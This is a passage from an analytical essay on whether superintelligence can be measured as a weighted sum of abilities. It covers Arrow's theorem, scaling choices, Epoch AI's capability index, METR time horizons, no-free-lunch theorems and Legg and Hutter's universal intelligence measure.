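Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to Brown's sum because the sum uses more than rankings. Arrow allowed only rankings because he saw no sense in adding one person's satisfaction to another's. The same worry applies to adding points for planning to points for recognising faces. Adding them requires a proper numerical scale for each ability and an exchange rate between the scales. The economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds for numerical scales without an exchange rate. The weights in Brown's formula are such exchange rates. So the theorem doesn't refute the formula, but it shows that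 rankings alone can't replace the weights. The formula also requires scores beyond the human range to measure more than the order of minds.

Grading minds in each domain is another way to avoid Arrow's theorem. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) includes grades among the kinds of information that theorists have learned to combine since Arrow. Yudkowsky's labels, from infrahuman to optimal, could serve as grades if each meant the same level of achievement in every domain. We could then give each mind its median grade across domains, which for M is infrahuman. Brown's sum ranks M far above every human, so the result depends heavily on the rule we choose even when the theorem no longer applies.

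A defender of totals can also accept that the number is artificial and ask whether it is useful, as economists do with price indexes. If bread becomes 10 per cent more expensive and computers 20 per cent cheaper, there is no single correct figure for how much prices have changed overall. Costs fall by 5 per cent for a household that spends equally on both, but rise by 4 per cent for one that spends four-fifths of its money on bread. If every price doubles, however, every index doubles too, whatever its weights, and there has clearly been inflation. Statisticians can take the weights for a price index from what people buy, but there is no equally obvious source for the weight that face recognition should have in an ability total.

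Despite his doubts about general intelligence, Hanson defended an index of this sort. According to a summary by Kaj Sotala in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, he pointed out that the simplest economic models use a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think. Yudkowsky replied that nine women can't have a baby in one month, and that a hundred times as many researchers are not equivalent to the same researchers working a hundred times as long. An index that treats them as equivalent may predict well while the mixture of these factors stays roughly constant, and badly once it changes. Brown wanted to use his total to predict what would happen when minds with very unusual mixtures of abilities appeared.

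## Can ability be measured beyond the human range?

Calculating total ability requires a level for each domain as well as a weight. On Brown's graph, the level is the height of a column, and a superintelligence would have columns taller than any human's. Hal Finney raised the problem of deciding these heights on the day Brown posted.

### Finney's objection and Brown's answer

Finney thought the proposal was a great start, but the "difficult issue" was how to scale the vertical axis. With people, testers can collect a range of scores and then set whatever mean and standard deviation they like. There are no scores to collect beyond those of the best human. Some tests have a maximum score of 100 per cent, while others, such as tests of how many numbers someone can remember, are open-ended. But even with open-ended tests, Finney couldn't say how much better a mind would have to do to have an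 IQ of 400 instead of 350, or what either figure would mean.

The IQ formula can assign scores beyond the human range. An IQ of 350 is 16.7 standard deviations above the mean, which on a bell curve means one person in about 10⁶², while 400 means one in more than 10⁸⁸. Only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so we can't infer from either figure what such a mind could do.

Finney also imagined a person who "cheats" on the memory test with pencil and paper. Suppose people recall 7 digits on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and someone who is average at everything else writes down 100 digits and reads them back. That is 93 standard deviations above the mean on one subtest. On the ten-subtest IQ test described earlier, the formula would turn this into an IQ of about 290, which is in Brown's transhuman range. (Publishers cap the subtest scores, so no real test gives this result.)

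Finney accepted that such aids make a person effectively more intelligent, and thought this was one reason our culture has advanced since caveman days. But he didn't think the person deserved the higher score, because the test was supposed to measure the capacity of a brain, not of a sheet of paper.

In reply, Brown proposed testing each ability separately with a customised, open-ended test, weighting the tests by "subjective importance", and combining the results into an open-ended IQ scale. He would have given the digit test little weight, arguing that such simple abilities correlate with intelligence in humans but mean nothing by themselves. He said people would regard an otherwise average person who could memorise thousands of digits as a curiosity.

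He then conceded that the combined score would not really be meaningful for a mind without a "reasonably human distribution of abilities". An enhanced human and an AI could both have an IQ of 500 without being equivalent, since he expected the AI to do far better than the human in some areas and far worse in others. But Brown had wanted a definition that covered every kind of mind, and a superintelligence is less likely than almost any other mind to have a human distribution of abilities.

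The concession needn't defeat the definition. Two households can have equal incomes even if they buy completely different things. But a pound is worth the same to the shopkeeper whoever spends it, and Brown's tests have no such unit. Removing the ceiling from a test doesn't make its points equal in size. Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) gives vocabulary as an example. Anyone can count words, but learning 1,000 more is not the same improvement for someone who knows 2,000 as for someone who knows 30,000.

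### The same minds on a logarithmic scale

The choice of scoring scale can affect which minds count as superintelligent. Suppose two testers rank the four example minds in the same order in every domain, but the second tester records the base-10 logarithm of each of the first tester's scores. On the second tester's scale, every tenfold improvement adds one point, whether from 10 to 100 or from 100 to 1,000.

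| | Mathematics | Language | Social judgement | Planning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| Human B | 2.18 | 2.04 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 7.92 |
| Machine M | 3.00 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 6.60 |
| Machine N | 2.11 | 2.11 | 2.11 | 2.11 | 8.46 |

M's total was 1,050 on the first scale, far above the human range. On the second scale, its total is below both humans', and its original mathematics score would have to rise from 1,000 to 25,000 for its total to match A's. The two humans have also swapped ranks. The weights and every mind's abilities are the same as before. Of the comparisons with A, only N's lead does not depend on the choice of scale, because N is ahead of A in every domain.

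Neither tester is unreasonable. On the first scale, going from 100 to 1,000 in mathematics is nine times as big an improvement as going from 100 to 200. On the second, it is about 3.3 times as big. Knowing who is better than whom doesn't help us choose between the two scales.

Brown's sum requires an interval scale, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in ability. The position of zero doesn't affect a ranking by totals, because adding 50 to everyone's planning score raises every total equally. The size of the unit doesn't affect the ranking either, as long as the weight changes to match. But calling a total "astronomically large" also requires a true zero. Lewis compares this to temperature, where 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C.

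### Scales that extend with the tests

Educational testers have a way round the 100 per cent ceiling, which they developed to compare students who sat different exams. Item response theory estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together, using only the results. Epoch AI, a research group, applies it to AI systems in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The tests here are benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for AI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates a system's expected score *p* on a benchmark to three unknowns:

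ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a*(*C* − *D*)

*C* is the system's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the slope, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates systems near its level. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, so a system whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. To go from 20 to 80 per cent, a system needs about 35 more index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

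The scale can extend upwards because the tests overlap. Suppose an old system scores 88 per cent on an easy test and 12 per cent on a hard one, and both slopes are 1. The formula puts the system 2 units above the easy test and 2 below the hard one, so the hard test is 4 units more difficult. If a new system then scores 88 per cent on the hard test, it is 4 units above the old system and 6 above the easy test. It would score 99.8 per cent on the easy test, too close to the maximum to distinguish it from slightly weaker or stronger systems, but its lead can still be measured on the hard test.

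Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The equation has no natural unit, and it has no natural zero because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. They therefore set the scale by giving one easy benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put OpenAI's GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index instead sets its scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

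Epoch AI notes that the index has no maximum score, but in practice it can't measure ability beyond what its benchmarks test. If a system answered everything correctly, its best-fitting capability would be infinite, so Epoch AI treats a perfect score as 99.9 per cent and includes a system only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent. The top of the scale is also uncertain because most systems score close to zero on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues suspect that this makes those benchmarks look harder than they are.

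Tests can measure ability beyond the human range if people can check answers they couldn't find themselves. Astronomers could check Einstein's prediction, and anyone can check the factors of an enormous number by multiplying them. The index is calculated only from AI scores, so it doesn't depend on human performance. This is a drawback for Brown's purpose, because a score of 150 doesn't show whether GPT-5 is above or below the human range. To use his categories, we would have to give people the same tests.

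Epoch AI also publishes indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which resemble the separate open-ended tests that Brown wanted. It scales each one to match the general index, so a mathematics score of 160 means that a system does as well at mathematics as one would expect from a system with a general score of 160. This makes the domains comparable by reference to a population, much as an IQ test does, but the population is made up of AI models. A mind with a very different mixture of abilities would again be hard to place on this scale.

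### Do equal gaps on the index mean equal amounts of ability?

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear and says that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis argues that the data can't support this, because the size of the gaps comes from the S-shaped curve the method assumes, much as the gaps between IQ scores come from the bell curve.

The formula counts an improvement from 80 to 90 per cent on a benchmark as exactly twice as large as one from 50 to 60 per cent. Going from 50 to 60 per cent raises the odds of success from 1 to 1.5, which multiplies them by 1.5. Going from 80 to 90 per cent raises them from 4 to 9, which multiplies them by 1.5 twice. With a straight line instead of an S-shaped curve, the two improvements would be equal. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 per cent, and Lewis points out that it fitted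 the scores about as well, explaining 86.8 per cent of their variation against 86.4 per cent for the S-shaped curve.

Lewis concedes that a different curve would change the fine detail but leave the broad picture much the same. He is more worried that the benchmarks change along with the systems. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards. Around the same time, developers started to release reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and researchers produced many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If the benchmarks shifted towards what the new models did best, that shift may explain some of the acceleration. Lewis found some support for this, since benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, but he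 calls his analysis far from conclusive.

Some important claims about AI progress depend on whether ability can be measured beyond the human range. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's progress on the index had about doubled. "Twice as fast" is meaningful only if a recent point on the index represents as large a gain in ability as an earlier one, though the newest models are better than their predecessors either way.

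The gaps do have a definite meaning in the special case where every test has the same slope. One extra unit of capability then multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question. Chess ratings work like this, with games in place of questions. A player rated 100 points above an opponent has about a 64 per cent chance of winning, whether the opponent is a beginner or a grandmaster. Ratings also extend easily past the human range, because chess programs can play one another.

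Even in chess, equal steps in the odds of winning needn't be equal steps in skill. The best programs never lose to a human, so the odds in their favour are effectively infinite, but nobody would call them infinitely better at chess. Much of their advantage comes from never making a clear mistake. They draw against each other so often that tournament organisers start games from unbalanced positions to find out which program is stronger.

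### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, uses a more familiar unit, human working time. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50 per cent. METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) with 170 tasks, and later expanded the set to 228. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark most of them.

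As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task as quickly as possible and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI system then attempts each task several times. The chance *p* that a system completes a task of length *t* follows almost the same equation as Epoch AI's index:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

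Here *h* is the system's time horizon and *b* is a slope. Epoch AI has to estimate each benchmark's difficulty, whereas METR uses the logarithm of the human time as its measure of difficulty. When *t* equals *h*, the system succeeds on half its attempts. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon doesn't measure how long a system works. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and of the tasks close to that length, it always completes about a third, always fails another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

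The horizons have grown extremely fast:

| AI system | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 53 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week |

The later figures are much less certain than the early ones. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reported that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence for an upper limit on its ability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview and notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

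The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from a new set of much longer tasks, which METR used for its update of 20 November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which means it grows about tenfold each year.

Human time gives the scale a true zero and a unit with a meaning outside the calculation, but equal gaps in time are not equal gaps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 26 AI systems and estimates from the data how difficulty rises with human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though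 both are tenfold increases. Outside that region, each doubling in human time adds a roughly constant amount of difficulty.

Measuring progress in hours rather than doublings gives much stranger results. As Lewis points out, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 added another 426. By that measure, one upgrade would count as a bigger advance than the whole previous history of AI. The same upgrade was 1.3 doublings, compared with about 6.2 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

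The logarithm example has a real counterpart. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of a system's time horizon rises roughly in a straight line with its capability score. Their formula predicts horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. GPT-5's capability score is only 1.05 units higher than GPT-4's, but its predicted horizon is about 48 times as long, so the same progress looks steady on a graph of capability scores and explosive on a graph of time horizons.

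Lewis gives a reason to prefer the logarithm for measuring ability. Among people, too, a modest difference in skill can make an enormous difference in how long a task takes. A mathematics student may solve in an hour a problem that would take someone else weeks with a textbook, and METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors at jobs taken from METR's code. Few people would conclude that the engineers were ten times as able. But hours may be the better unit for estimating how much paid work a machine could replace. Brown could have argued for either measure, because he wanted his total to predict the rate of technological progress.

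### When no human can do the task

Time horizons depend on people finishing the tasks, which is already a problem with the current tasks. METR had no usable human times for 29 per cent of its 228 tasks and used expert estimates instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

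The time one person needs to finish a task will eventually stop working as a unit of measurement, because some tasks would take longer than a lifetime. A forty-year career contains about 80,000 working hours, which is eleven doublings from a working week. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the trend would reach that length in early 2030. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, so longer tasks would have to be single projects, and nobody could time one person doing them. Researchers could instead estimate the time for a team, but the answer would depend on how well the team divides up the work.

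Other tasks are beyond most people however long they have. Lewis asks how long an average physicist would have taken to discover general relativity in 1915. Einstein took about eight years, but an average physicist might never have discovered it. If so, the task has a length only for certain people, and a task that nobody could do has no length. Epoch AI's index can still include such a task, as long as somebody can check the answer.

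If the time a task takes people measured difficulty in every domain, it would also solve another of Brown's problems, because planning and mathematics would share a unit. But people recognise a face in about a second, no matter how hard that is for a machine, and METR found that human time was a poor guide to AI success on video-understanding tasks. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

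Both methods have the most trouble with tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR's November update included some of these tasks. In one, AI models designed new tests for AI systems. METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. People can still tell that these answers are worse than their own. If a machine became much better than its graders, they might recognise that its work was good without being able to say how good.

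People could measure M's mathematical ability far beyond the human range, because they can check proofs they couldn't have found. A machine with equally superhuman social judgement might get no more credit than the best human, because its graders couldn't recognise anything better. Brown's total would then favour machines whose strengths are easy to check.

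## Which problems count, and how much?

Calculating a total requires a list of domains and a weight for each, even if every ability has a perfect scale. Brown thought there might be infinitely many domains, but he counted only the "relevant" ones. He also called the effect of people's ideas about importance a "distortion" of the area under the curve, which suggests that the area has a true value apart from those ideas. But Brown made subjective importance part of the method a day later, when Finney pressed him about scores. He never explained which domains were relevant or whose sense of importance to use.

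### How Machine M loses its lead

These choices can change the ranking completely. The table gives the totals of the four example minds under three schemes. The numbers are comparable only within a column.

| | All four domains equal | Mathematics 0.1, the others 0.3 each | Social judgement split into ten domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 400 | 100 | 1,300 |
| Human B | 410 | 93 | 860 |
| Machine M | 1,050 | 115 | 1,140 |
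| Machine N | 520 | 130 | 1,690 |

In the middle column, the tester gives mathematics less weight. M gets 100 points for mathematics and only 15 for everything else, so it falls below N. B, the inept genius, also falls below A.

In the last column, every domain has a weight of 1 again, but the tester has replaced social judgement with ten separate domains, such as negotiating, comforting people and spotting lies. Each mind scores the same in each of the ten as it did in social judgement. M had more than twice the highest human total on the shorter list, but its total now falls between the two humans' totals, so it is human-equivalent in Brown's terms.

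Brown had no rule for where one domain ends and the next begins. Finney, who suggested drawing the abilities as separate columns, suspected that they might seem separate partly because of factor analysis, the statistical technique psychologists use to group tests. The technique always produces distinct components, whether or not the mind has distinct parts.

People who test AI systems have the same difficulty. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) observes that tasks that look different can test the same skills. It proposes that adding a copy of a task should not change the result, but a plain average does not meet this condition. A tester who followed this rule would merge the ten identical social domains back into one, and M would rank first again.

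Real tasks are rarely exact copies, though. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) points out that earlier remedies offer no guarantee when a copy differs even slightly from the original. Its goal is weights that also resist near-copies, which requires a measure of the distance between tasks. That measure may itself depend on whom we test. Negotiating and comforting might be close together for people, while a sales program could be very good at one and very bad at the other.

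Removing duplicates also doesn't determine how much each domain matters. If social judgement is ten times as important as mathematics, the tester with the long list got the right answer by accident.

### Counting every possible problem equally

The no-free-lunch theorems show why we can't avoid judging importance by including every possible problem and giving them all the same weight.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied search methods, which look for good solutions by trying one possibility after another. If three closed boxes can each hold a coin or be empty, there are eight possible arrangements. One searcher opens the left box and then the middle one. Another opens the left box, then the right box if there was a coin and the middle box if there wasn't. Across the eight arrangements, both searchers find two coins twice, one coin four times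 and nothing twice. A cleverer rule can't improve on this, because whatever a searcher has seen, half of the arrangements still possible have a coin in the next box it opens.

The general theorem compares any two methods *r* and *s*. A problem *f* assigns a value to each possibility, and *d* is the sequence of values that a method finds in *m* tries. Then

Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *r*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *s*)

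where both sums run over all possible problems. Every sequence of results is equally common for both methods, so any score based on the results has the same average. If the goal is to find the highest point in a landscape, a method that always climbs does no better on average than one that always descends.

This version of the theorem has several conditions:

- There are finitely many possibilities and finitely many values.
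- The average counts every possible problem equally.
- Only new possibilities count as tries, so a forgetful method pays no penalty for looking in the same place twice.
- The score depends on the values found and ignores the time or computing power used.

Learning from examples has the same limit. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves it by counting. If each of ten days is either sunny or rainy, there are 1,024 possible records. After nine sunny days, two records still fit, one with sun on the tenth day and one with rain. If all the records were equally likely at the start, the nine sunny days are no evidence about the tenth. More generally, under the same assumption, if every question has *k* possible answers, each answer to a new question has probability 1/*k* no matter how many other answers the learner has seen.

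Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares two scientists. One always chooses the learning method that best predicted data it was not trained on, and the other always chooses the method that predicted such data worst. Averaged over every possible world, the two scientists do equally well.

So if Brown's domains were all the possible problems of this kind, with equal weights, a superintelligence and a lottery machine would have the same total. The area under equal weights is the same for everybody. Minds differ in total ability only because some problems count more than others, so "distortion" is the wrong word for our ideas of importance.

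The theorems apply more narrowly than this suggests. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which all methods tie on a finite set of equally weighted problems: the set must contain every rearrangement of each problem in it. With three boxes, 15 of the 255 possible sets of arrangements meet this condition. With four boxes, 31 of 65,535 do. The problems people care about are unlikely to meet it either. For example, neighbouring points on a real map usually have similar heights, but most rearrangements of the map would scatter low points among high ones.

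*No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the result also no longer holds when the possibilities are all the real numbers, except in a few extreme cases. A faster mind could still get a higher total if the tests rewarded speed.

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against equal weights because intelligence can only work in worlds with some regularities, and an equally weighted average consists mostly of chaos. Wolpert agrees that nobody should read the theorems as recommending equal weights. But he adds that knowing the world has regularities doesn't tell us which method suits it. We have to specify which regularities, since different ones would favour different methods.

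He and Macready express a method's expected performance as a sum over problems, with each result weighted by the probability of meeting that problem. This has the same form as Brown's weighted sum.

People could agree on those probabilities without a proof. Wolpert notes that scientists dispute almost every assumption they build into learning methods, including the preference for simple explanations, but nobody disputes testing a theory on new data. That practice also assumes some problems are more likely than others, though it is very hard to write down which.

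### Legg and Hutter's weights

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did write down a full set of weights. Their measure in *Universal Intelligence* is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all environments μ. Its parts are:

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. The list includes every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
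- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 30 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 20.

Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should choose the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. The same principle applies when an intelligence test includes a question such as finding the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Under Legg and Hutter's weighting, agents that choose the simplest explanation do well on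 average.

Unequal weights also mean that the no-free-lunch theorems don't apply to the measure. According to *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016), all search methods perform equally well on average only if problems that differ only in how the same values are arranged are equally likely. This condition fails when problems with shorter descriptions get more weight. A program can describe coins in the first hundred of a million boxes much more briefly than coins in a hundred random boxes, so the orderly arrangement gets far more weight.

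Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure because it can only play chess, which is a single environment with a tiny weight. They rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. This fits the common view that Deep Blue was narrow.

Legg and Hutter suspect that humans may not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses. If so, a program could outscore us by mastering a vast number of simple abstract games, without being better than us at any human occupation. "Superintelligent" would mean extraordinarily adaptable, but most of the score would come from very simple environments. It couldn't mean having an astronomically large total, because every score is below 1.

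Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested replacing K with a measure that also counts how long the environment's program runs. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to turn the definition into a practical test.

The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter's argument does have a gap, because the razor is advice about which explanations to believe, and they use it to decide how much success counts. Describing a hospital ward takes a much longer program than describing a guessing game, but that doesn't make success on the ward less important.

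### What a different reference machine can do

The complexity of an environment depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short in one computer language may be long in another. If one machine can imitate another with a translating program of *q* bits, switching between them adds at most *q* bits to any description. No weight can then shrink by more than a factor of 2^*q*, but this factor is about 10³⁰ for a translating program of only 100 bits.

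Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could alter the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple.

Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect could be. They describe an environment in which one first action, say "left", leads to "heaven", where the agent gets the maximum reward for ever, and another leads to "hell", where it gets nothing for ever. They then choose weights that give this environment 99.9 per cent of the total. Any agent that starts with "left" scores more than 0.999, and any agent that makes the wrong choice scores less than 0.001, regardless of how they perform in all the other environments.

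Changing the weights in the same way can raise or lower almost any agent's score. AIXI is a theoretical agent that no computer can run, and it gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. Leike and Hutter prove that under some other choice of weights, AIXI's score is arbitrarily close to zero while the best agent's score is close to 1. They also prove that any policy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score under some choice of weights.

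An agent can also harm itself by assuming the wrong weights. If AIXI starts out nearly certain that breaking some arbitrary rule leads to hell, it obeys the rule as long as the rewards are reasonable, and so never learns that the belief is false. Its score under the usual weights can then be close to the minimum.

These strange choices still give every environment some weight, so the definition allows them. Leike and Hutter consider the machines behind them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One proposal was to rate machines by how easily they imitate one another, but the procedure never produces final ratings. Another is to require short programs that translate to and from a standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard.

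Dropping the weights doesn't solve the problem either. Leike and Hutter prove that if all computable environments count, no agent can do at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. For each agent, there are environments that reward what it does and punish anything else, so even an agent that does nothing beats a superintelligence in some of them. Good's requirement that a machine surpass us in "all" intellectual activities therefore makes sense only for a limited list of activities.

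I think the result refutes Legg and Hutter's claim that their measure is free of subjective criteria, but it doesn't make the measure useless. An agent that does nothing scores highly only if someone chooses the weights to produce that result. Legg and Hutter found that the ranking of their simplest agents hardly changed between natural choices of machine. People who fix one machine in advance can also still compare agents on it.

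### Weights from the world we live in

Another response is to judge an agent in the real-world environment that humans have to deal with, rather than across all possible environments. *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* attributes this suggestion to Goertzel, on the grounds that most other environments are irrelevant to anything the agent will face. "Superintelligent" would then mean far better than people at problems that actually arise.

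But if we weight problems by how often they arise, we get odd results. Recognising faces, which most people do many times a day, would count for far more than devising a new theory of gravity, which physicists need once every few centuries. Counting what people ask of AI has a similar drawback. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) records how often different occupational tasks come up in conversations with AI systems. It warns that AI can't necessarily do common tasks reliably, and it tests ability separately. Weights based on these counts would still be biased, since people presumably bring AI more of the tasks it already does well.

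Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that calling a system generally intelligent has no definite meaning until we specify the tasks, their probabilities and the resources allowed. If the probabilities could be anything, a mind's guaranteed score would be its score in its worst domain, which is 130 for N, 100 for A, 50 for B and 10 for M.

Majumdar also warns that a small change in the probabilities assigned to tasks can change whether a system counts as superintelligent. Suppose a system must succeed on 95 per cent of tasks, weighted by probability, and fails at only one extremely rare task. If that task's share rises to 6 per cent, the system no longer qualifies. Majumdar calls such changes "arbitrarily small", but the proof requires a change larger than the permitted failure rate, which is 5 per cent here, so a system that passes comfortably is less easily disqualified than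 the phrase suggests.

Weighting domains by economic value is attractive because money measures them all in the same unit and has a true zero. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tests AI agents on complete projects from real markets for remote work. Under this weighting, a superintelligence would be a machine whose work was worth enormously more than any person's.

Weights based on prices change when a machine becomes good at something. Suppose customers spend 40 per cent of their money on mathematics and 20 per cent on each of the other three skills. Weighted by these shares, M's total is 410 and N's is 130. M then makes mathematics so cheap that its share drops to 10 per cent, while each of the others rises to 30 per cent. M's total falls to 115, below N's, although M's abilities haven't changed. Price-based weights also leave out unpaid work, such as caring for a relative.

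*JobBench* (2026) criticises tests that choose tasks by economic value for "telling a replacement story". Its own 130 tasks, from 35 occupations, draw on a survey in which more than 1,500 people rated which of their duties they would like AI to take over. This seems a good way to find out which AI systems people would welcome, but a poor way to weight tasks in a measure of intelligence, because people may most want to hand over their dullest work and keep the parts that need their best thinking.

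In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make human interests part of the definition. They doubt that humans are truly general, and propose aiming for an AI that can learn to exceed us at "anything important that we can do" and fill gaps in our skills. "Important" has the same role as Brown's "relevant". An AI could meet this definition without having skills that nobody values, but people who value different things would disagree about whether it met the definition.

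Testers can at least check what their tests leave out, however the weights are chosen. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) matched 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks to 1,016 occupations. It recommends covering more domains and skills, using realistic and complex tasks, and reporting results in finer detail. By contrast, *A Definition of AGI* gives ten broad domains equal weight.

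Choosing which problems to count, and how much, is easier when the total has a definite purpose. *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* is about whether an AI could outwit us if its goals conflicted with ours. For that purpose, deception and planning should have a lot of weight and making cheesecake should have none. An employer choosing software would need different weights.

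Brown wanted to use his definition to examine the prospects of enhancing intelligence and to predict what a superintelligence could do. His earlier formula for technological progress also required a figure for researchers' intelligence, and for that he could have weighted each ability by how much it contributes to research. Mathematics and engineering would count heavily, and social judgement would count to the extent that researchers need it to work together. Under this weighting, a machine that designed better computer chips than any human team could be superintelligent even if it couldn't hold a conversation. Writing better plays than Shakespeare would not make a machine superintelligent if it knew no engineering.

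## Can great strength in one domain make up for weakness in others?

People who agree on the domains, scales and weights must still decide how to treat a mind's weaknesses. In Brown's sum, enough mathematical ability can make up for any lack of social judgement, and he accepted that a superintelligence might have little or no ability in some domains.

Whether this is reasonable depends on how many abilities each problem needs. If each needs only one, a mind's output is the sum of what it achieves in each domain, and Machine M can prove theorems just as well despite being clumsy in conversation. If every problem needs mathematics, language, social judgement and planning together, M will fail at nearly all of them, however good its mathematics is.

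### What a lopsided mind can do

Some problems that require only one ability matter a great deal. A machine that could only do mathematics might find a fast way to break the codes that protect banks. This is presumably why Sanders and Casar's proposed ban also covers dangerous AIs with narrow abilities.

Another person can also supply the missing ability. Brown's inept genius may have a colleague who deals with the customers, and M could work with someone who does its planning. The pair might then achieve almost as much as a single mind with both sets of abilities, but the score would belong to the pair, as with Finney's person and the pencil and paper.

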